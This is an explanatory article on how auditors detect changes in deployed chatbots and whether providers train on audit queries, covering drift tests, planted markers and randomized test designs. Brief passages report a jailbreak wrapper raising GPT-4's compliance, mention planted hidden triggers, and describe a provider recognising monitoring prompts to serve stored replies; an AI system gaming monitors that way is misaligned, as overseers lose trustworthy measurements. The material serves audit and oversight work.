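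The change was still serious for a company whose software depended on the old format, but it wasn't evidence that the model had lost its ability to program.

The auditor's 200 forbidden requests have the same weakness as the 500 primes, because refusing is always the right answer. A chatbot that had started refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, could also go from 40 failures to 24. Chen and colleagues found a similar drop in GPT-4, which answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5 in June. When they wrapped the questions in a well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. They thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer. To tell whether the model had become better at recognizing forbidden requests or was just refusing more often, an auditor would need to add harmless requests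 that resemble the forbidden ones.

The critics could test the March model after June because OpenAI still offered it as a dated version. Having a dated version also makes exposure easier to rule out. If the March version really was frozen, nobody's questions could have changed it, and an auditor could run the same test on both versions on one day, without an earlier wave of testing.

### Betting on scored answers

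An auditor who tests continually needs to control false alarms as answers accumulate. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that requires only black-box access.

The auditor picks a scoring program that rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example by toxicity. For each prompt, the program scores one answer from a baseline model, such as the version a regulator certified, and one from the current model. The auditor bets that the two models' scores differ, using a small neural network to set each bet. The network is trained only on earlier pairs, so each bet is fixed before its result is known.

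The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each pair multiplies that wealth by

(1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) / e<sup>ε</sup>

Here *b* is the baseline model's score, *b*′ is the current model's score, and φ is the network's output for a score. The tolerance ε is the amount of change the auditor will accept. If the models differ by at most ε, no betting strategy can increase the expected wealth. If they differ by more, the network learns where the scores diverge and the wealth tends to grow. The auditor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false alarm. For a 5% risk, this threshold is 20.

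Suppose φ(*b*) is 0.3 and φ(*b*′) is 0.1 for every pair. With no tolerance, the wealth grows by 20% with each pair and passes 20 at the 17th. With a tolerance of 0.076, it grows by about 11% with each pair and passes 20 at the 29th. A real test takes longer because some bets lose.

If the model hasn't changed beyond the tolerance, the chance that the wealth reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the auditor keeps testing. This avoids the false alarms that accumulate over a series of separate quarterly tests.

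Richter and colleagues tried the method on three open-weight models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They removed each model's safety training by fine-tuning and saved ten versions along the way. With 2,000 prompts and no tolerance, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When nothing had changed, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. They ran this check only 24 times per model, which means at most one false alarm each, so the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence that false alarms are rare.

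Choosing a tolerance is harder. One option was 0.0038, the measured distance between Llama 3 and itself under different sampling settings. The researchers had fine-tuned five versions on unrelated tasks, and all five had become more toxic. At this tolerance, the test flagged all of them. At two other tolerance settings, it wrongly flagged one of these versions in 3 of 24 runs. The researchers calculate that chance would produce a result like this at most 8.6% of the time, if they measured the true distance correctly.

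The method can miss a change confined to a few unusual prompts, such as a hidden trigger planted in the model. It also needs a reliable scoring program, and nobody has a good one for behaviour like deception.

Richter and colleagues send the same prompts to both models, but their guarantee depends only on the overall spread of scores from each. An auditor could therefore compare stored baseline scores with scores on new prompts drawn at random from the same source, without resending exposed prompts.

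### Tracking token probabilities

Some changes are too small to show up in scored answers. Before choosing each token, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These log probabilities contain far more information than the chosen token alone.

Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities that come with it. They do this repeatedly in two periods and average each token's values within each period. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

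*S* = average over tokens of | average before − average after |

To judge whether *S* is large, they pool all the responses, randomly split them into two groups many times, and recompute *S* each time. If only 3 of 1,000 splits give a value at least as large as the real one, a difference that large would appear about 0.3% of the time if the model had not changed.

In tests on slightly altered copies of five open-weight models, the method had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeating 100 algebra questions from MMLU. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with the letter "x" as the prompt and $332 with the algebra questions.

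In experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one real chat between a user and GPT-4. It cannot show which chat caused the change. It had much more trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and made far smaller changes to the weights.

Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights users might expect to stay fixed. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

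These findings have no measured false-alarm rate because nobody outside the providers knew when the models had changed. Frequent testing also requires a strict threshold. An hourly test with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year, so the researchers counted a change only when the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

The main obstacle is access. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned log probabilities.

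### Tracking border inputs

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from the output tokens alone. They look for *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but a border input's first token varies among the tied ones.

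Low temperature makes these ties extremely fragile. If one token's internal score is higher than the other's by δ, and no third token is close, the model picks it with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−δ/*T*</sup>)

where *T* is the temperature. With a tie, δ is 0 and the probability is 50%. Suppose a small change to the weights raises δ to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the probability becomes 51.2%, and detecting the difference would take thousands of samples. At a temperature of 0.01, it becomes 99.3%, and a handful of samples will usually show it.

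Exact ties between possible first tokens occur fairly often because computers round their numbers and servers add noise, though in theory they should be very rare. To find them, the auditor sends thousands of very short prompts three times each and keeps the ones that give more than one first token, called border inputs. The auditor then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. In later checks, the auditor draws three more samples from each of five border inputs and compares them with the reference.

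The simplest rule raises an alarm if a token appears in one set of samples and not the other. With two equally likely tokens, three new samples all come out the same a quarter of the time, so this rule would give a 25% false-alarm rate for a single border input. With ten samples, the rate falls to about 0.2%. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead average the size of the difference over the five inputs and raise an alarm when that average crosses a threshold.

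The border-input method reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered copies of nine open-weight models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best earlier black-box method reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. When the alteration was a single step of fine-tuning, the border-input method's AUC was still 0.87.

The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate run, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. To filter out brief disturbances, they counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more. The provider Together AI had announced one of the eight changes, which redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

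The researchers excluded expensive endpoints, so these results provide little evidence about the largest commercial models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was no longer visible.

### Alarms without a cause

Neither form of tracking shows why a model changed. New weights, different chips and new standing instructions can all change the same measurements. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes found with log probabilities, two didn't answer and two declined to share details.

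An alarm also doesn't show that users would notice anything. The prompt "x" has no right answer, and a change in the first token of the reply may not come with any change in how the model answers a request about bomb-making. The scored-answer test is a better guide to what users would notice because it measures a behaviour the auditor has chosen, but the shift it detects could be an improvement.

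*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines a simple measure that helps with the next step. It sorts each response into a type, such as answering or refusing, and calculates

*D* = share of requests whose response type differs between two versions

If *D* is above zero, the auditor can inspect the prompts whose results changed. In the running example, *D* could be as low as 8%, if 16 prompts switched from compliance to refusal and nothing else changed. It could be as high as 32%, if all 40 prompts that failed in March passed in June and 24 others failed.

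Chance can also produce the higher figure. If every prompt has a 20% chance of failing on each attempt, two runs of an unchanged chatbot will disagree on about 32% of prompts. The auditor therefore needs to calculate *D* for two same-day runs before interpreting *D* for March and June. *D* also misses changes within a type, such as a correct answer becoming wrong, so *RADE* pairs it with a check on correctness.

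### Could monitoring prompts enter training?

A tracker that runs every hour sends its prompt 8,760 times a year, and a provider could collect those prompts like any others. None of these studies tested whether providers do this or what effect it would have.

Short prompts probably reduce the risk greatly. A year of hourly "x" prompts with one-token replies totals roughly 26,000 tokens, about a quarter of the 100,000 in one wave of the auditor's 200 prompts. A duplicate filter would remove most of these nearly identical messages, and the rest would contain almost nothing to learn. By contrast, repeating 100 algebra questions every hour would send the provider 876,000 copies of real test questions a year.

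If a provider trained on border inputs, the tracker might well detect it, because rewarding or imitating one of two tied tokens would break the tie. The alarm would be correct, since the weights had changed. Training that changes other answers but leaves the monitored one the same is more worrying. A provider could also produce this effect on purpose, by recognising the monitoring prompts and serving stored replies. Chauvin and colleagues think that this would risk visible inconsistencies elsewhere and damage the provider's reputation if anyone found out.

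The greater benefit of short prompts is that they reveal nothing about the auditor's real test. An auditor can send "x" every hour and use the 200 forbidden requests only after an alarm, which avoids exposing them in months when nothing has changed.

The cheapest trackers work only where the auditor can control the temperature or see token probabilities, which usually means an API. Consumer chat apps rarely offer either, but auditors most need to worry about exposure there, because providers most often train on users' chats by default in those apps.

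## Checking whether a provider trained on the auditor's queries

An auditor can test whether a provider trains on audit queries by planting markers in them. The auditor writes several equally plausible versions of a piece of text, picks one at random, sends it, and keeps the others secret. After the provider releases a new checkpoint, the auditor tests whether the model favours the version they sent. If the provider didn't train on the query, the model would favour that version only by chance, and the auditor can calculate the probability of that happening.

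Ordinary checks for leaked test data lack this comparison. A model that reproduces a benchmark question may have learned it from any copy online, and a model that assigns a sentence high probability may have trained on many similar sentences. Neither possibility explains why a model would favor the version the auditor happened to pick, as long as the auditor never publishes that version.

### One string out of 1,000

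Suppose the auditor generates 1,000 random strings of 80 characters, draws one, and includes it in messages to the chatbot. The other 999 stay on the auditor's computer. After an update, the auditor measures how probable each string is according to the model and ranks all 1,000, with the most probable first. If the sent string has rank *r*, then

*p* = *r* / 1,000

This p-value is the chance of a rank at least that good if the model learned nothing from the messages. Third place gives *p* = 0.003. The model may well prefer some strings to others, perhaps because they contain common letter pairs, but this doesn't invalidate the p-value, because the draw was equally likely to pick any string.

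Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, developed this test for copyright holders who want to know whether a developer trained on their documents. They rank strings by the model's average loss:

loss = −average of log(probability of each token, given the text before it)

A low loss means the model assigns the string a high probability. To calculate the loss, the auditor needs the model's probabilities for text the auditor supplies, which consumer chat apps don't provide. Some APIs return probabilities only for the words the model writes, so even API access may not be enough.

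### Twenty invented facts

An auditor who can't see token probabilities can plant invented facts and ask about them later. Suppose the auditor invents 20 facts that each have two equally plausible forms, such as an island's lighthouse being green or red. The auditor tosses a coin for each fact to decide which form to send. After an update, the auditor asks the chatbot to choose between the two forms of every fact and counts how often it picks the one that was sent.

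If the chatbot learned nothing, each answer matches the coin toss half the time. The chance of 15 or more matches is

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2<sup>20</sup> = 0.021

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 matches. Fourteen or more matches would happen by chance 5.8% of the time, so 15 is the lowest count that meets the usual 5% standard. The calculation still holds if a chatbot always says lighthouses are red, because the coin was equally likely to choose red or green.

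Twenty facts are enough only if the model learns them fairly well. If training leads it to pick the sent form 90% of the time, the auditor will get at least 15 matches in about 99% of tests. This falls to 80% of tests if the model picks the sent form 80% of the time, and to 42% of tests if it does so 70% of the time. With 100 facts, the auditor would need 59 matches and would almost always get them even if the model picked the sent form only 70% of the time.

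The auditor should fix the wording of the questions in advance and randomize the order of the two options. Otherwise, someone who knows that "green" was the version sent might unintentionally ask a leading question. The auditor should also ask the questions from a clean account, although this doesn't rule out memory shared between accounts.

Where the fact appears in the conversation may also matter. Some providers may train the model to imitate only its own answers, in which case a fact that appears only in the prompt could have little effect. The auditor can get the fact into both the prompt and the answer by asking the chatbot to rewrite a paragraph about the lighthouse.

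*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) tested a similar approach by planting invented facts in training documents. It found that asking the model simple questions could still reveal these facts after post-training, without access to token probabilities. Because the facts read like ordinary text, they survived data filtering better than random strings or repeated templates.

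### Each check uses up its markers

When the auditor asks whether the lighthouse is green or red, the provider receives both colours. If the provider trains on that question, the model will have seen both forms of the fact, and the auditor can't use it again. Ranking the 1,000 strings has the same problem, because the auditor has to submit the 999 secret ones to get their probabilities. An open question, such as "What colour is the lighthouse?", reveals neither form, but the provider may still log and train on the colour in the chatbot's answer.

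An auditor who expects to check after each of three updates can plant 60 facts in the first wave, then ask about a different 20 each time. If the auditor applies the 15-match rule at every check, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 6%.

Stopping early saves more facts, but it needs a different calculation. An auditor who asks one question at a time and stops as soon as the count of matches looks high will raise too many false alarms. *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) solves this with a running confidence interval. The auditor asks about the facts in random order and, after each answer, calculates a range for how many matches the full set would produce. Once the bottom of the range reaches a preset threshold, the auditor can stop and conclude that the provider trained on the markers.

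The range is reliable across all steps together, so the auditor can check it after each answer and still keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%. If the auditor stops early, the facts they haven't asked about remain usable later. With only 20 facts, there may be few left over, so stopping early is most useful for larger sets.

### Detection rates in experiments

Researchers have mostly tested markers by planting them in documents rather than chats. Wei and colleagues added the same random string to many documents in a dataset of 100 million tokens, then trained models with 70 million parameters on it. Detection improved as they marked more documents, but marking more than about 200 made little further difference. Longer strings also worked better, because averaging the loss over more tokens reduced its chance variation.

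More training data weakened the marker in the 70-million-parameter model but barely affected it in one with 410 million parameters. To study a much larger model, the researchers tested BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, on hashes that were already in its training data. Hashes are long, random-looking codes that software computes from files or text. The researchers compared BLOOM's loss on each hash with its loss on new random codes of the same length. They estimated that detection was reliable for hashes that occurred at least 90 times, though one 128-character hash stood out very clearly after only 12 occurrences.

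BLOOM's training data contained 341 billion tokens. Even if every character of a 128-character hash counted as a token, 90 copies would make up about one part in 30 million of that data. So a marker can leave a measurable trace even when it makes up a tiny share of the data, at least in a very large model.

Smaller models may need many more copies. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues planted synthetic passages, or "traps", in public-domain books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens. They then compared the traps with passages generated the same way but left out of the training data. The table gives the AUC (0.5 means guessing) for their best detection method, which divides the model's loss by another model's loss.

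| Length of trap | Repeated 10 times | Repeated 100 times | Repeated 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

The model trained on each book twice, so it saw every trap twice as often as the table shows. Less predictable traps were easier to detect. For the longest and most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the least predictable.

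An AUC of 0.639 is too low for an auditor to conclude much from one trap, but the auditor can combine the results from many. Suppose the auditor plants 100 traps of 100 tokens, repeats each 100 times, and later compares each with one unsent alternative. About 64 comparisons should favour the sent trap. The auditor needs at least 59 for a significant result and would get that many roughly 87% of the time. But this would take a million tokens, ten times as many as a 200-prompt audit.

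Huang and colleagues obtained much higher detection rates by marking a larger share of the data. They used a paraphrasing program to write two versions of each of 1,000 sentences, and put a randomly chosen version of each into a set of 10,000. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on the whole set. After one pass through the data, their method detected the markers in all 20 runs on each of three datasets. It detected nothing in the model before fine-tuning.

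An auditor's markers would never make up a tenth of a commercial provider's data. In tests on image classifiers with only 1% of the images marked, the method succeeded in 8 of 20 runs on one dataset but in all 20 on two others. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024), which proposes a rival method, tested Huang and colleagues' approach on an image classifier with little marked data and concluded that auditing in this setting remains a major challenge.

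These three experiments show that the statistics work when markers reach training. None involved sending markers to a commercial chatbot and waiting for an update, so an auditor can't use them to predict how many messages to send to a particular provider.

### Guessing without random assignment

*Membership inference* uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a particular item was in its training data. Unlike the marker tests above, it usually requires no preparation, so an auditor could try it on the original 200 prompts after an update. But items the model trained on may differ from other items in ways that also affect its behaviour.

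In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply membership inference to coding benchmarks. They fine-tune a "shadow model" on some benchmark problems and compare its answers to those problems with its answers to the rest. For each answer, they measure how closely the program resembles the official solution, whether it passes the tests, and how predictable it is to the model. A classifier trained on these differences then predicts which problems another model was trained on.

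The researchers first tested the classifier on four models that they had fine-tuned on known benchmark problems. Its average AUC ranged from 0.89 to 0.95. It fell to 0.73 for StarCoder-3B, whose original training data they could check for earlier leaks. They acknowledge that these results may be optimistic, because fine-tuning on a small set of problems leaves a stronger trace than an accidental leak into a huge dataset.

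They also tried the method on a real leak. Earlier researchers had found 108 problems from the APPS benchmark in the training data of StarCoder-7B. The classifier flagged 65% to 69% of them, depending on the shadow model. But when these were mixed with 108 other APPS problems, only 59% to 64% of the flagged problems were known leaks. So the classifier also flagged roughly 40 to 50 of the other 108, though some of those may have leaked undetected.

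That error rate would be a serious problem if leaks were rare. If 50 of 1,000 items had entered training and the classifier performed at about the same rates, it would flag about 33 of the 50 and around 400 of the other 950. Fewer than one in ten flagged items would have been trained on.

A model's ability can also look like leakage. A more capable model passes more tests and often writes code closer to the official solution, whether or not it has trained on the problem. Zhao and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty in their simulations by randomly splitting each benchmark into problems used for training and problems held out. An auditor who applies the classifier to a commercial model has no such split, so high scores could mean either that the model trained on the problems or that it could solve them well without having done so.

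A common phrase can also be predictable to a model that never trained on the particular document containing it. Meeus and colleagues found that passages repeated more often in The Pile, a large public collection of text, also tend to be more predictable. Comparing frequently repeated passages with rare ones therefore doesn't, on its own, show how much of the difference comes from repetition. Meeus and colleagues avoided this problem by generating all their traps the same way and deciding at random which to plant.

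Huang and colleagues point out that membership inference alone does not guarantee a limit on false accusations. Their method uses the same kind of score, but only to compare the sent and unsent versions of each item. A poor score makes the test less likely to detect training, but it doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, because the auditor chooses which version to send by coin toss.

### Why a negative result is weak

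If the chatbot picks only 11 of the 20 sent forms, the provider may still have trained on the auditor's queries. The simplest explanation is that the auditor checked too soon, before any checkpoint trained on those queries went live. The provider could also have removed the markers, or the model could have learned too little from them for its answers to change.

Markers must be repeated, so filters that remove duplicates are a problem. Meeus and colleagues note that most of these filters remove duplicate documents but not passages repeated across different documents. An auditor who sends the same message 90 times is sending 90 duplicate documents, so it is safer to put the marker in 90 different conversations. Repeating it 90 times in one conversation might not work either. In BLOOM, two hashes that occurred many times left only weak traces because most of the occurrences were in the same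 document.

*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests varying the trap slightly each time so that a filter for exact duplicates misses it. Quality filters could still catch odd-looking text, and a provider that knew about the traps could remove them. A privacy filter might also delete a random string because it looks much like a password. *LexiMark* (2025) hides its marker by replacing selected words with rarer synonyms, and reports better detection than earlier methods with almost no change in meaning.

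*Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems* (Huang, 2026) describes a way to clean marked training data that makes detection harder while keeping the data useful. A determined provider could use this method, so the marker test is better at catching a provider that routinely trains on queries than one that is trying to hide it.

Markers can also become harder to detect over time. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's loss on a random string fell when the string appeared in training and slowly rose again while it was absent. With a product like Composer, which Cursor can update every five hours, an auditor who waits a month might miss a marker that was detectable on the first day.

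A negative result is most misleading when training changes how a model behaves without teaching it facts. In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, a few hundred ratings made a model write insecure code, but thousands of ratings did not change its open-ended answers about an invented animal. A provider that learned mainly from ratings might make its chatbot refuse more of the 200 forbidden requests without teaching it the colour of the lighthouse. The auditor would then find no sign of training, even though training had contaminated the main test.

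Differential privacy would also hide the markers, but with less harm to the audit. If the guarantee covers everything the auditor sends, with ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, training on the facts can raise the chance of 15 or more matches from 2.1% to at most about 2.3%. The same guarantee would limit the effect on the 200 prompts, so the auditor would have less reason to worry about training that the marker test missed.

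### What a positive result proves

Eighteen matches out of 20 would happen by chance only about once in 5,000 tests. If the auditor has ruled out memory and kept the facts off the internet, this is strong evidence, unavailable from any policy document, that the provider trained on the markers.

A positive result can also test a provider's privacy claims. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) randomly includes or leaves out each of many examples, then guesses from the finished model which ones it trained on. If the provider promises a given ε for each example, and δ is negligible, the share of correct guesses shouldn't exceed

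e<sup>ε</sup> / (e<sup>ε</sup> + 1)

by more than chance allows. That limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73.1% for ε = 1. An auditor who made several hundred guesses and got 90% right could reject both claims.

However, the provider may have treated the markers differently from the test prompts. It might keep a harmless paragraph about a lighthouse but discard requests for help with a crime. Putting the invented facts inside those requests would make the same filters more likely to apply to both, though it would change the wording of the test. The auditor may also have treated the two differently, by sending each marker 100 times and each test prompt only once.

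Even if the provider trained on all 200 prompts, the number of matches doesn't measure how much the failure rate changed. A model can learn that the lighthouse is green and still comply with 20% of forbidden requests. To measure the bias in the audit score, the auditor has to apply the same random choice to the test items themselves.

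## Test designs that measure the effect of earlier testing

To measure the effect of earlier testing, the auditor writes more items than the first wave needs and randomly assigns them to an *exposed set* or to one of several *sealed sets*. The auditor sends the exposed set in every wave. Each sealed set stays on the auditor's own computer until the auditor sends it, in one wave only.

Since chance made the split, the exposed and sealed items should be about equally hard for the chatbot. If it fails fewer exposed items than fresh ones in the second wave, the cause is either luck or the earlier sending. Two subtractions separate the changes that a repeated test mixes together:

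exposure effect ≈ failure rate on exposed items in wave 2 − failure rate on fresh items in wave 2

change over all relevant inputs ≈ failure rate on fresh items in wave 2 − failure rate in wave 1

A new checkpoint, a server fault or a stricter filter doesn't bias the estimated exposure effect if it affects all items equally. But the estimate doesn't show whether the exposure worked through retraining, memory or filters.

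### 36 failures out of 200 fresh items

In the example with 12 failures, the chatbot failed 40 of 200 items in the first wave and 12 of the same 200 in the second. Suppose the auditor also opens a sealed set of 200 items in the second wave, and the chatbot fails 36 of them.

| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed items minus fresh items, both in wave 2 | 12 points lower | 6 to 18 points lower |
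| Fresh items in wave 2 minus wave 1 | 2 points lower | 10 points lower to 6 points higher |

For failure rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, measured on *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> items, the margin on either side of the estimate is

1.96 × √( *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/*n*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*<sub>2</sub> )

The 12-point gap is too large to be due to chance, so the score on the repeated items is misleading. It is still unknown whether the chatbot has improved for everyone else.

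For some decisions, the auditor needs only the failure rate on fresh items. The chatbot failed 36 of 200 fresh items, so its true failure rate is probably between 13% and 24%. If a rule caps failures at 10%, the chatbot breaks it, although it would have passed on the repeated items alone.

If 36 of the exposed items had also failed, the gap would be zero, with a margin of about 7.5 points either way. An exposure effect of more than about 8 points would then be unlikely, which may be enough for an auditor looking for large changes.

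An auditor who needs only the current failure rate can drop the exposed set and use every query for fresh items. The exposed set is useful mainly when earlier results came from repeated items and someone needs to know how far to trust those results.

### How many items a small change needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% standard, the auditor needs roughly this many items in each wave:

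*n* ≈ 7.85 × ( *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) ) / ( *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub> )²

| Fall from a 20% failure rate | Items needed per wave |
|---|---|
| 10 points | About 200 |
| 5 points | About 900 |
| 2 points | About 6,000 |
| 1 point | About 25,000 |

Detecting the 12-point exposure gap takes only about 110 items in each set, by the same formula. Two hundred items are therefore enough to catch a badly contaminated test but far too few to confirm a 2-point improvement. Sending each item 20 times doesn't solve this, because it only gives a better estimate of how the chatbot handles those 200 items, which are still a sample of just 200 from all the requests that matter.

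The numbers improve if the provider still serves the old checkpoint under a dated name. The auditor can then send each fresh item to both checkpoints on the same day, so that differences in difficulty between items cancel out, as they do in the betting test of Richter and colleagues. If *D* is the share of items whose result differs between the two checkpoints, the requirement becomes approximately

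*n* ≈ 7.85 × *D* / (change in failure rate)²

With *D* at 8%, detecting a 2-point change takes about 1,600 items instead of 6,000. If failures are so random that *D* is around 31%, there is no reduction in the number of items needed.

Auditors may also need fewer queries if they choose the most informative ones. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for auditing models that score text, such as hate-speech detectors, for differences in accuracy between social groups. The method fits two stand-in models to the answers received so far, one with the largest group difference those answers allow and one with the smallest. It then queries the texts on which the two disagree most. On a classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased, the method came within 0.02 of the true difference after 144 queries on average, compared with 5,956 for ordinary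 sampling balanced across groups. The figure for ordinary sampling is very unstable, with a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652. On GPT-4.1-mini the reduction was smaller, from 1,748 queries to 340.

Sending fewer queries exposes fewer items, which is an advantage here. But the method measures a difference in ranking accuracy rather than a failure rate. It also chooses items based on the model's earlier answers, so the items it sends are not a random sample of the pool. Comparing them with the unsent items would mix the effect of exposure with the effect of selection. An auditor using the method should first split the pool at random, then let the method choose only from the part assigned to each wave.

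### Spillover to fresh items

Fresh items can change because of the first wave too, if they resemble the items the auditor sent. The gap then understates the full effect:

gap = effect on exposed items − spillover to fresh items

Suppose the failure rate after the update would have been 20% without the first wave. Training on the 200 prompts cuts it to 6% on those prompts and to 18% on the fresh ones. The full effect on the 200 prompts is 14 points, but the gap between them and the fresh prompts is 12. The auditor would probably attribute the other 2 points to the provider's general progress.

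That mistake is about what caused the change, and the 18% may still be right. Spillover is a bigger problem when the auditor's items resemble one another more than they resemble real requests. Auditors often write items from templates, such as one sentence about making a dangerous substance, filled in with 20 different substances. If every template appears in both sets, the chatbot may learn to refuse that sentence. Its answers to the fresh items will then look safe, even though it still helps users who phrase the request differently.

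The remedy is to assign whole templates at random, and then items within them. An auditor with 40 templates of 20 items each might pick 20 templates for exposure and send 10 items from each in the first wave, which makes 200. In the second wave, the auditor sends those 200 again with their 200 unsent siblings, plus 200 items from the templates that have stayed sealed. The results might look like this:

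| Items in wave 2 | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Sent before | 6% |
| Never sent, from a template the auditor used before | 12% |
| Never sent, from a sealed template | 18% |

Here 6 points of the difference come from the particular items and another 6 from their templates. Without the sealed templates, the auditor would have found a gap of only 6 points and reported a failure rate of 12%. The auditor can use topics instead of templates if they expect the chatbot to generalise across wordings within a topic.

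Assigning whole templates makes the comparison less precise, because items from one template tend to pass or fail together. With 10 items per template, the uncertainty grows as if the sample had shrunk by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between results within a template. If ρ is 0.1, 200 items carry about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the interval for a 12-point gap between exposed items and sealed templates widens to roughly 3 to 21 points. More templates with fewer items in each would help more than longer templates.

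To detect spillover that affects every template equally, the auditor would need a copy of the new checkpoint trained on everything except the first wave, and only the provider could make one. The old checkpoint, if the provider still serves it, is an imperfect substitute because it lacks not only the auditor's items but also everything else that went into the update.

### Solomon's four groups

Researchers who study people have a similar problem, because answering a questionnaire about exercise may prompt someone to exercise. In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed randomly assigning people to four groups. Two groups receive the treatment and two don't, and only one group in each pair takes a test beforehand. All four take the final test.

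In an audit, items play the part of the participants and the provider's update plays the part of the treatment.

| Solomon's group | Equivalent in an audit |
|---|---|
| Tested beforehand, treated | Exposed items on the new checkpoint |
| Not tested beforehand, treated | Fresh items on the new checkpoint |
| Tested beforehand, untreated | Exposed items on the old checkpoint |
| Not tested beforehand, untreated | Fresh items on the old checkpoint |

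With people, comparing the two untreated groups isolates the effects of practice and memory, as *Promoting coping competence for psychological stressors in nursing training* explains. A frozen checkpoint can't remember the first wave. If memory and filters haven't changed either, a difference between exposed and fresh items on the old checkpoint comes from luck in the split or in the answers, and the auditor can subtract it:

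exposure effect ≈ (exposed − fresh, new checkpoint) − (exposed − fresh, old checkpoint)

If the old checkpoint fails 20% of the exposed items and 21% of the fresh ones, the fresh set was slightly harder, so the estimate falls from 12 points to 11. If the provider has withdrawn the old checkpoint, testers can make only the basic comparison of exposed and fresh items in the top half of the table.

Solomon's main concern was that the first test might change how well the treatment works. *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) reviewed ten studies that used his design. The clearest example is a Norwegian study that trained secondary-school students to teach their peers about sex. Among students who had filled in a questionnaire beforehand, 70% of those with the training had used a condom the last time they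 had sex, compared with 51% of those without it. Among students who had not filled in the questionnaire, the figures were 43% and 52%. An ordinary trial, in which everyone answers the questionnaire first, would have found a 19-point benefit that did not exist among students who had not answered it.

That result comes from 403 students, and the pattern was weaker and no longer statistically significant after 12 months. Across the ten studies, McCambridge and colleagues found inconsistent evidence that a first test changes behaviour and little evidence that it alters the effect of a treatment. They concluded that there were too few good studies to settle either question. People's reactions to questionnaires also can't be used to estimate how strongly a language model reacts to training data. Auditors can use the same experimental layout, but they have to measure the size of the effect on the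 system under test.

### Carry-over between searches

Audits of search engines are a closer precedent, because they showed that one query changed the results of a different query. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters. The second results page included the shop's Hawaiian branches.

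To find out how long this carry-over lasted, they used two browsers. One searched for a term, waited, and then searched for a second term, while the other searched only for the second. They ran this 50 times with different pairs of terms and varied the wait. When the wait was under 10 minutes, the two browsers had on average seven of ten results in common. After 10 minutes the carry-over disappeared, so in the main study they left 11 minutes between searches. They found no carry-over on Bing or DuckDuckGo. These measurements describe search engines as they were in 2012.

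The second browser was an untouched comparison because this carry-over stayed within one browsing session. After retraining, a second browser no longer provides that comparison, since everyone uses the changed model. A longer wait between tests reduces carry-over from a session's memory, but it can increase carry-over from retraining because the provider has more time to train on the queries and release the updated model.

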